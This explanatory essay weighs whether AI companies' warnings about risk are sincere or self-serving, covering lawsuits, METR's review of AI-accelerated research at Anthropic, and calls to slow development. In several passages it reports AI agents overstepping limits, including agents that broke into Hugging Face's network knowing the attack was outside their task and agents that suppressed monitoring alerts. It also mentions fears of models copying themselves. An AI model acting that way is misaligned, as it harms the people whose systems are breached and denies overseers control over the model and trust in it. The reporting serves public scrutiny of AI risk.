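Khlaaf is less convincing when she says that basic engineering "could have perfectly prevented this incident". Better monitoring would probably have caught the agents sooner, since they were active for days. But they escaped through a flaw unknown to the software's makers, which basic precautions are not designed to guard against. Khlaaf also objects to describing the models as if they had intentions. METR found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and joined it anyway. People can disagree about whether that counts as intent, but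 the answer makes little difference to the company whose network they entered.

TechCrunch's editors disagreed about the publicity value of such events. The Chinese news site Ifeng summarised their discussion in *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026). Kirsten Korosec thought that stories of models breaking their limits may show off a company's technology even when nobody plans it, though she accepted that many of the people raising the alarm were sincerely worried. Sean O'Kane replied that the Hugging Face attack and similar events did not look like carefully packaged publicity, and gave the impression that some companies did not fully control their models. A similar point had come up in an earlier episode of their podcast, where TechCrunch's summary was that sloppy security was just as much to blame as the model.

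O'Kane's reading fits the evidence better. Publicists are unlikely to have chosen a story in which the company loses track of hundreds of agents and another company has to stop them. Korosec may still be right about how investors could react, but a company can profit from an accident it did not want.

Poor security doesn't make the threat less real, either. If the agents got out partly because OpenAI was careless, then carelessness at AI companies is part of the danger. But poor security does affect how much the attack reveals about the models' skill. Alderson pointed out that Hugging Face is unusually exposed, because its business involves running code and models that strangers upload. The break-in is therefore weaker evidence that the same agents could get into a bank.

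### What the incident cost OpenAI

Fortune (2026) reported that within days, security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI to publish more than its seven-point update, which seemed to have little detail compared with Hugging Face's 23-page report. A coalition of state attorneys general also demanded answers, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. OpenAI said it had shut down the unreleased model and tightened its internal controls, even though the tighter controls slowed its research.

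California sued OpenAI on November 16. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a judge to declare OpenAI a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from them. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta describing the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents".

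No court has ruled on these allegations. Bonta is an elected politician who may gain from suing an unpopular company, and the figure of 80 depends on what he counts as an incident. OpenAI answered that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. This defence is also an alarming claim about the whole industry, and OpenAI has an interest in making it because it spreads the blame.

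The costs are strong evidence that OpenAI didn't want the attack, but weaker evidence about why it admitted to it. Hugging Face had already called in the authorities and outside investigators, who might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway. By July 21, OpenAI was probably choosing between disclosing its role and waiting for someone else to reveal it.

OpenAI also had a formal reason not to make its models sound too capable. Under its safety policy, a model reaches the "critical" level for hacking if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems without human help. The company has promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified suitable safeguards. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, wrote that the attack seemed to meet that description. This is arguable, because Hugging Face is one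 company and the policy refers to many systems. OpenAI said it would review the question once its investigation was complete. A company could therefore gain from promoting its model's abilities to customers while assuring its own safety committee that they fall short of the level that would halt development.

The lawsuit may also make other companies less candid. Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's own disclosures, among them a report that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and its finding, in a research paper, that more capable models were harder to supervise. A lawyer at a rival company who reads the complaint could reasonably conclude that it is safer to write less down. A legal duty to report such incidents would weaken that incentive, because companies would then also face a penalty for staying silent.

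In a personal essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of METR's investigators called the attack a major warning shot and said it "might be the last one we get". Nobody can test that last claim. But warning shots are useful only if people hear about them, and one in June had gone unreported.

### Silence and reassurance

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

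The delay is hard to explain if OpenAI was using rogue agents as advertising, since an agent that can get into a national health system would impress any investors who admire dangerous models. The delay fits better with OpenAI either not knowing what its agents were doing or not wanting others to know. These explanations have different implications for OpenAI's honesty, but the Australian public went without a warning in both cases.

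The government could not have learned anything from OpenAI's silence, because it had no reason to think OpenAI had something to report. In July, by contrast, the victim caught the intruder, and OpenAI gave its account within five days of the victim's. Two incidents are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that observers should ask whether a company had any choice about disclosing a danger before crediting it with candour.

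OpenAI faces similar accusations about ordinary uses of ChatGPT. Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports on a June lawsuit in which Florida accused the company of marketing ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks. By November, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm to children or dangerous advice to adults. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT. The lawsuits do not prove that OpenAI concealed risks, but the alleged motive is easy to understand. Warning people that ChatGPT gives bad medical advice might persuade them to stop using it, unlike warning them about superintelligence, which leaves today's product looking impressive.

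Anthropic, the company that critics most often accuse of spreading fear, was accused in June of playing down a danger. It had just released Claude Fable 5, the public version of a model in the same class as Mythos. David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, said Anthropic had publicly described a security flaw in Fable as "not serious", according to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site that relayed his remarks from another outlet, Odaily. He said the US government and the parties that tested the model disagreed, and thought the flaw was enough to undermine the model's security and might help people use it as a cyber weapon. Sacks accused Anthropic of preaching safety and then keeping its consumer product online instead of dealing with the flaw first.

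This is Sacks's version of the dispute, and he had been attacking Anthropic since the previous October. His account is reliable on what he was complaining about, but not on everything Anthropic said or how bad the flaw was. Still, Anthropic might have wanted to call a flaw minor, because in June it had a model on sale and a serious flaw could have forced it to interrupt those sales. In April it was withholding Mythos Preview, so describing that model as dangerous did little harm to its business.

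The dispute was about a specific threat, so testing could settle most of it without anyone having to decide whom to trust. A tester could exploit the flaw to see what Fable 5 then does that its safeguards should have prevented, and check whether an attacker could get the same help from another model. Two honest testers might agree on those results and still disagree about whether the flaw is "serious", because the word has no fixed meaning. If the government's testers had such results, their records would be much better evidence than Sacks's summary of their opinion.

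Treating every flaw as serious would also have drawbacks. According to Platformer, the Trump administration had made companies limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. A month after the Fable dispute, Hugging Face found that it could not use commercial models to analyse the attack on its own network, because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safety measures, but it advised other companies to have a model of their own ready before an attack.

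Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in October 2025, of playing down a flaw in June 2026, and of fear-mongering again in August. All three accusations could be true, because a company can exaggerate the power of its technology when it wants a law or a customer's attention, and understate a fault in a particular product when somebody wants that product taken off the market. But anyone who accepts all three can't correct for Anthropic's bias by assuming that it always overstates risks, or that it always understates them.

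### Companies that say nothing

Most companies that use AI do not sell it, and a bank or a retailer gains little by telling investors that its software might discriminate or leak data. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) measured how many of the world's largest listed companies publicly acknowledge any risk from AI. They took the 100 largest and drew another 100 at random from the next 900. They checked 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, against a list of 24 risks. A language model did the first classification, and people reviewed it. The standard was generous, since a company got credit for recognising a risk even if it did not say how it would respond.

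Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledged none of the 24 risks, though the margin of error puts the figure anywhere from 54% to 70%. Among the top 100 the share was 32%, which implies about 65% for the other 900. Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity.

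The companies that build general-purpose AI were selective too. Of those in the sample, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was publicly traded when the researchers chose the companies. It therefore lacks the firms whose warnings cause the most argument, and the firms it does include seem to warn much less than the debate about hype would suggest.

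A company may leave a risk out of its annual report because it never thought about it, or because it is managing the risk without telling competitors how, so an omission does not prove that the company is hiding something. The researchers may also have missed some statements, because only 16 of the 173 companies they emailed for corrections and missing documents responded. An Australian bank paid for the work and reviewed its design, and some of the companies in the sample help to fund the research group. The researchers say that no funder influenced the results, and any bias toward the funders would probably have made companies look better than this.

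The study also compared companies' statements with the judgements of 272 experts on AI risk. Companies were more likely to mention a risk if the experts thought their sector was vulnerable to it, so a mention is some evidence of vulnerability. But even in sectors the experts called extremely vulnerable to a risk, most companies did not mention it. If the experts are right, an investor who took their silence as a sign of safety would usually be wrong. The companies the experts held most responsible for dealing with a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it.

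### Correcting in the wrong direction

An observer who discounts every danger that AI companies report, on the grounds that "they profit from fear", becomes less accurate whenever a company has already understated the danger. The charge fairly describes some statements by some companies, but the same company can overstate some dangers and understate others. METR, for example, said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

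Suppose an observer halves all of Arden's figures. In April Arden tells investors that its model can break into 40% of small company networks, although its tests showed 20%, so halving gives her the right answer. In June Arden tells a regulator that 10% of attempts to get round the model's safeguards succeed, when its tests showed 20%. Halving that figure gives 5%, a quarter of the true rate, so she would have been closer if she had believed Arden. She would do better to ask each time who Arden was talking to and what it would lose if they believed the worst. The answers suggest which way a figure may be wrong, but she needs the test results to find out by how much.

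## Anthropic's claim that AI is speeding up its own research

The risk report that METR thought too mild came out in August 2026. Ten weeks earlier, Anthropic had cited the same trend, AI speeding up AI research, as a reason for the world to prepare to slow down.

Favaro and Clark (2026) wrote in *When AI builds itself* that Anthropic was handing a growing share of its research to Claude. AI research is mostly a cycle of thinking of a way to improve a model, writing code to try it, running the experiment and working out what the result means. If AI did all of this, a model could build its own successor, which Favaro and Clark call recursive self-improvement. They said this had not happened and was not inevitable, but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

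The main danger is that people would run out of time. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build a model, and each model makes the research for the next one 1.5 times as fast. The second model takes 8 months, the third a little over 5 and the fourth about 3.5. A three-month safety test fits easily into the first of these gaps but nearly fills the last. The speedup could also stall. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, or if experiments have to wait for chips, faster coding would not shorten the gaps between models by much.

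The Council on Foreign Relations also raised the fear that such models might put their own survival first and copy themselves across the internet. Anthropic's data are only about speed, so they are not evidence for or against this.

### The June post and its critics

Most of the new evidence came from inside the company. Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025, and Claude was writing more than 80% of the code they added. Claude reached that share too late to meet Amodei's forecast about code. Favaro and Clark also said that Claude could match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment.

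They also cited public tests. The length of task that models could reliably complete was doubling roughly every four months, instead of every seven, as it had before. Their first example was Claude Opus 3, which managed four-minute tasks in March 2024. A year later another model managed an hour and a half, a 22-fold increase, and a year after that another managed 12 hours, an eightfold increase. These examples fit a faster rate than the earlier one, but three models are too few to show whether the rate was still rising or was falling in 2026.

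Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the development of the most capable models. They did not propose that Anthropic stop alone. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes them as saying that a slowdown that let "the least cautious actors" catch up could leave everyone less safe.

The timing made people suspicious because Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public only days before, and investors had recently valued it at close to $1 trillion. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says he doesn't think the warning was "a genuine call to slow down". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, had written that the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train".

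Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), proposed a test of sincerity. If the company with the best model wants progress to slow, it should bar itself from using that model to research new ones and let everyone else use it. Anthropic was doing the opposite. Following Howard's rule would have signaled sincerity by giving up an advantage, so the company's failure to follow it is some evidence against its sincerity. But a company could sincerely want progress to slow and still refuse because it fears less careful rivals. Clark's own explanation, in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), was that it is best to "give people a sense of what's coming".

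The critics' best argument was about what the coding figures show, not about Anthropic's motives. Giansiracusa said that more AI-written code shows that the technology is helpful, not that it has made "a great leap". On the forum LessWrong, Thomas Kwa of METR analysed what the eightfold figure might imply, in a post that he says some of his colleagues disagree with. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code and half on other work that every piece of code requires, such as deciding what to try. Even if Claude wrote code instantly, the other work would take as long as before, so output could at most double. Eight times as much code would mean either that AI has also sped up the other work, or that engineers now write a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered with before. One reader of the post recognised the second pattern, saying he could test more product ideas than before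 but found good ones about as often.

Staff opinions are no better as a measure. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a trial from early 2025 in which programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they thought they were faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to help argue that the danger from automated research was very low. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because its own tests and other evidence supported it.

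Although outsiders had good reason in June to reject Anthropic's main statistic, they had little basis for concluding that its research was not speeding up.

### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

Anthropic then let METR look at its records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, covers work that METR did between August 12 and October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

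METR used test results instead of counting code. It measured how fast scores were rising on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The data included models that Anthropic had never released, with the date on which most employees could first use each one. This matters because a company can use a model for research months before the public hears of it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The data on unreleased models makes that argument harder to believe.

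| Estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of test scores | 1.9 times (range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same analysis with other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic had made about two years' progress in one year. The figures in the table vary widely, and the lowest would mean almost no acceleration. METR also relied on evidence it could not publish, and some of its team disagreed with the overall judgement.

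Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This makes the finding more credible, because people who report a larger speed-up than they expected have probably not just found what they were looking for. However, METR has the same interest in alarming results as the UK's AI Security Institute. It also disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

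The cause was harder to establish than the speed. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thought other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If the speed had doubled and the contributions are additive, then without AI's help Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

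Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause of the speedup either. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one researcher told METR people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A twelvefold gain in how fast staff work is compatible with a twofold gain in the models, because a researcher who codes an experiment in ten minutes may still wait a week for the result.

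METR could not determine whether the gain extends beyond "well-specified tasks", meaning tasks a computer can grade. Much of research is deciding which questions are worth asking, and no test in the index measures that well. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, or its scores from that time too low, and either would make the later rise look larger. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. It had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check halfway through.

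METR learned that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", early hints that this could change soon. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, slowing the company. That makes the process less likely to stall soon, but readers can't examine the reasoning because Anthropic removed the details.

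### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but it wrote that the company had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The removed material included estimates of how quickly Anthropic's methods were improving and forecasts for a future model.

Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right about the danger, this is a good safety reason, since publishing ways to do research faster would speed up the race. A company protecting trade secrets would also say this. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, said that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other labs how to go faster, and he admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder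 to check. The redactions are weak evidence about the company's sincerity, because an honest company and a merely secretive one would have cut the same pages.

Other METR reports have needed fewer cuts. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the danger of rogue AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few exceptions noted in the text. But how a company monitors its agents is probably less useful to a competitor than how it trains its models.

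Buyers usually assume that hidden information is unfavourable to the seller, but it isn't obvious which evidence would be unfavourable to Anthropic, since fast progress both attracts investors and alarms regulators. METR saw the hidden evidence and described in general terms every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. If that evidence had contradicted its conclusions, METR would have had to mislead readers about its own view, which would destroy the reputation it depends on. The redactions therefore give a reader little reason to think the twofold estimate is wrong, though they prevent her from finding an honest mistake in it.

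### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version, and Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup in progress from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

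The public sentence was true if the estimate was right. But someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably assume a factor of 1.3, and would not guess that the company considered a figure above 2 plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

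Anthropic has some control over that threshold as well as over the evidence. Its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the "updated threshold" for automated research, which the company had changed since the previous report. There can be good reasons for a change, but a company has an interest in where it sets its own threshold.

The rest of the report was fairly candid. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page report, notes that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less conviction than before, because its models had outgrown its best tests. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this raised his opinion of the company somewhat, on the assumption that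 it was not silently leaving out the worst. METR's comparison of the two versions shows that he was right to state that assumption.

### A rating by Claude and a statement to investors

In September Anthropic offered a more direct measure than lines of code: the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that this share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. The company's own models, under human supervision, had rated samples of its work to determine who was leading it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the method and a plan to embed outside evaluators in the company to monitor such figures.

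Claude's ratings of its own contribution could be biased in its favor, but a constant bias can't explain the rise from below 1% in February to 26% in August, provided that Anthropic used the same raters and definitions for both months. If the raters habitually gave Claude credit for 5% of the work that people led, the February share could not have been below 1%. Changes in the work itself could still have misled the raters. When a researcher and Claude pass a project back and forth all day, two honest people might disagree about who led it, and there were probably more such projects in August. The 26% also doesn't show how much faster research went, because Claude may have led the easiest quarter of the work.

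In its amended share-sale filing, dated November 10, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The policy applies whether a company observes the speed-up or only expects it. Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

American law holds such a filing to a stricter standard than a blog post. An investor who sues over an ordinary public statement generally has to prove that the company lied or was reckless. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over an important false statement or misleading omission in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated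 with reasonable care, so lawyers check the figures.

A company should be less likely to make a false claim in a filing than in a blog post. Suppose it would publish an impressive statistic in either place with probability 0.9 if the statistic were true. If the statistic were false, the company would publish it with probability 0.3 in a blog post and 0.05 in a filing. The likelihood ratio is then 3 for the blog post and 18 for the filing, so a reader who initially thought the statistic was 10% likely to be true should move to 25% after seeing it in a blog post, or 67% after seeing it in a filing.

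The threat of investor lawsuits adds less credibility to a company's warnings than to its boasts. Investors sue when a company hid a danger and its shares then fell, but they seldom have reason to sue over a danger that it warned about and that never arrived. Lawyers therefore list even remote risks in filings. The threat adds even less credibility to statements about what a company expects. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, though it can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis.

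Anthropic's sentence about the threshold is partly a boast and partly a warning, but it mostly states an expectation. It is good evidence that the company believes the acceleration is coming, because an insincere opinion would expose it to lawsuits, but weaker evidence that the company is right. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, disagrees with Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that, on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold "has already been crossed".

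### How far each kind of check can move a doubter

Suppose a doubter thinks there is a 10% chance that Anthropic's progress has sped up by at least half. The table shows what her estimate might be after a favourable result from each kind of check, taken separately. The ratios are illustrative.

| Kind of check | Nearest example | What she still takes on trust | Ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
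| Company data | The June post and the 26% | The data, their selection and their meaning | 1.5 | 14% |
| Selected data shown to an outsider | METR's October review of another part of the August report | That the company left out nothing important | 3 | 25% |
| Free access for an outsider | None so far | The outsider's competence and honesty | 10 | 53% |
| Public replication | Tests of models that anyone can use | Very little | 100 | 92% |

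Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, and it made no redactions. The lack of redactions does not show that the check was thorough, because the reviewers could assess Anthropic's argument but had no way of finding facts the company had left out.

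For its November assessment, METR had more access than if Anthropic had simply selected the data, but less than free access. It saw more than it had expected, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and readers saw only part of what METR saw. A likelihood ratio of 6 would raise the doubter's probability to 40%. She should use a higher ratio if she knows and trusts METR's earlier work. She should not count the June post again as separate evidence, because METR studied some of the same company records.

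Public replication is the strongest check, but outsiders can apply it only to part of the claim. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models for METR and found that the length of task the models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. This is nearly twice as fast as the old seven-month rate and agrees well with the estimate from Anthropic's private data. Others can test the same models on their own tasks to confirm that AI is improving faster, but such tests can't confirm that AI is causing the speedup.

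### What would settle it

The speed of progress will become clearer within a year. The best public models can now complete tasks that would take a person up to 27 hours. If that length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 270 hours in November 2027. At the old rate, it would be about 90. Either rate would fulfil Favaro and Clark's forecast that in 2027 AI "could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks", since 90 hours is more than two working weeks. Good tests of this length may be hard to build, though. Kinniment and colleagues warn in their title that these abilities are "getting harder to measure".

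A second group of evaluators could address the problem of redactions by reviewing the same hidden evidence independently of METR, without publishing anything useful to a competitor. If they also arrived at about two, readers would no longer depend on one organisation's judgement. Mowshowitz also supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would mean the company no longer chose the evidence.

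The best way for Anthropic to test whether AI is the cause would be to randomly assign research teams to work with or without AI for three months, give them equal computing power, and measure how much each team's ideas improve a model. If METR's guess is right, the teams without AI should make about 60% as much progress as the others. If they made 95% as much, something other than AI would have to explain the acceleration. The teams would have to avoid sharing code, and three months may be too short for the most ambitious ideas. Anthropic also has a strong reason not to run the experiment, because it would fall behind its rivals while half its researchers worked without AI.

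## The call to slow down in September 2026 and the dispute over sincerity

AI companies usually say they can't slow down alone because they would fall behind their rivals. In September 2026, the heads of several companies said they wanted to slow down together. Dario Amodei made the most detailed proposal. Anthropic was leading the field and preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and critics asked what he stood to gain.

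### From the July petition to the November essay

On July 28, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The number of signatories rose from 1,134 on the first day to 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison.

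The petition had support from company leaders as well as staff. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An OpenAI or Anthropic employee therefore risked very little by signing. The petition was also connected to the companies' earlier warnings. In its endorsement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Anthropic said its own June research pointed to the need for such tools.

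The prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline is a standard problem in game theory. Each company may prefer everyone slowing down to everyone racing, but each does better by racing no matter what the others do. A company that sincerely wants a slowdown may therefore keep racing, just like one that only pretends to want it.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had helped train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon was leaving the industry. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

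Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. That admission is more credible than the percentage, because a company gains little from saying its safety research is behind, whereas it might benefit from claims that its technology is powerful.

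*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on September 12, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek similar agreements with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

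The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). The blogger notes that the two agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon had written that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, and Amodei's plan did not include one.

Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's essay. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called this a rare moment of agreement among competitors. *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reported that OpenAI would also delay its share sale. Anthropic went ahead with its own, and its shares were trading by late November.

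On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a possible US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving AI, and pacing of the most capable models. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He also revealed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, which Lotz (2026) reported under the headline *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

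### Critics who did not accuse anyone of lying

Coxon had written that the fear of extinction was "not a marketing stunt". Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, replied in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a risk can be real and also useful for marketing. He argues that very valuable companies need to sell very powerful technology, and nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end humanity. If AI can wipe out civilization, he writes, it can surely handle some work emails. He thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

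Serazio also recalls that prominent people called for a moratorium in an open letter in March 2023, and that investors have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. This shows that the letter did not deter investors, but not that it attracted them, because AI models also became far more useful over the same period.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball objects mainly to how the debate is framed and who gets to define the problem, and he says the real counter-argument is not about probabilities. He complains that commentators hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and assumed that people who build AI must know best. He thinks the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond everyone else's understanding, and that these men now seem to believe it.

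Ball is right that building a model doesn't make someone an authority on human extinction. Coxon knows things that outsiders don't, such as how models behave during training, but he has no special knowledge of how a society would respond to a rogue AI. Ball calls him a junior researcher, which is a reason to give his overall forecast little weight. His junior position matters much less for his claim that models often notice when they are being tested, because other people can check that. If the industry imposed its story on the public, that explains why many people believe it but doesn't show whether it is true.

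Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was boasting to investors of a $30 trillion market.

A general slowdown can help the leader. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and a new rule halves everyone's speed. The rival then needs six months to reach the point where Anthropic is today. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In the same essay he said that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Anthropic was not leading the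 field in 2023. His explanation for changing his mind is plausible, but so is the less flattering one that his view changed with Anthropic's competitive position. Anthropic could help settle this by still supporting a slowdown if it fell behind.

By the same reasoning, Altman's support is slightly better evidence of sincerity than Amodei's, because a slowdown could leave OpenAI in second place for longer. But after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also had reason to prefer rules for the whole industry to rules aimed at it alone.

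The older charge of regulatory capture returned too. David Sacks, a co-host of the *All-In* podcast and one of the charge's best-known supporters, had made it against Anthropic the year before. Some details in Amodei's second essay fit this charge badly. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he says that states should be free in most areas to pass stricter laws than Congress, and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking regulation to protect itself would normally want the opposite on both points. These are only stated positions, though, and Anthropic's lobbyists could still support a weaker bill.

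### Alexander's three arguments

In October the blogger Scott Alexander replied to people who called the warnings a conspiracy to raise share prices. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) calls such stories "clearly false" for three reasons: experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb".

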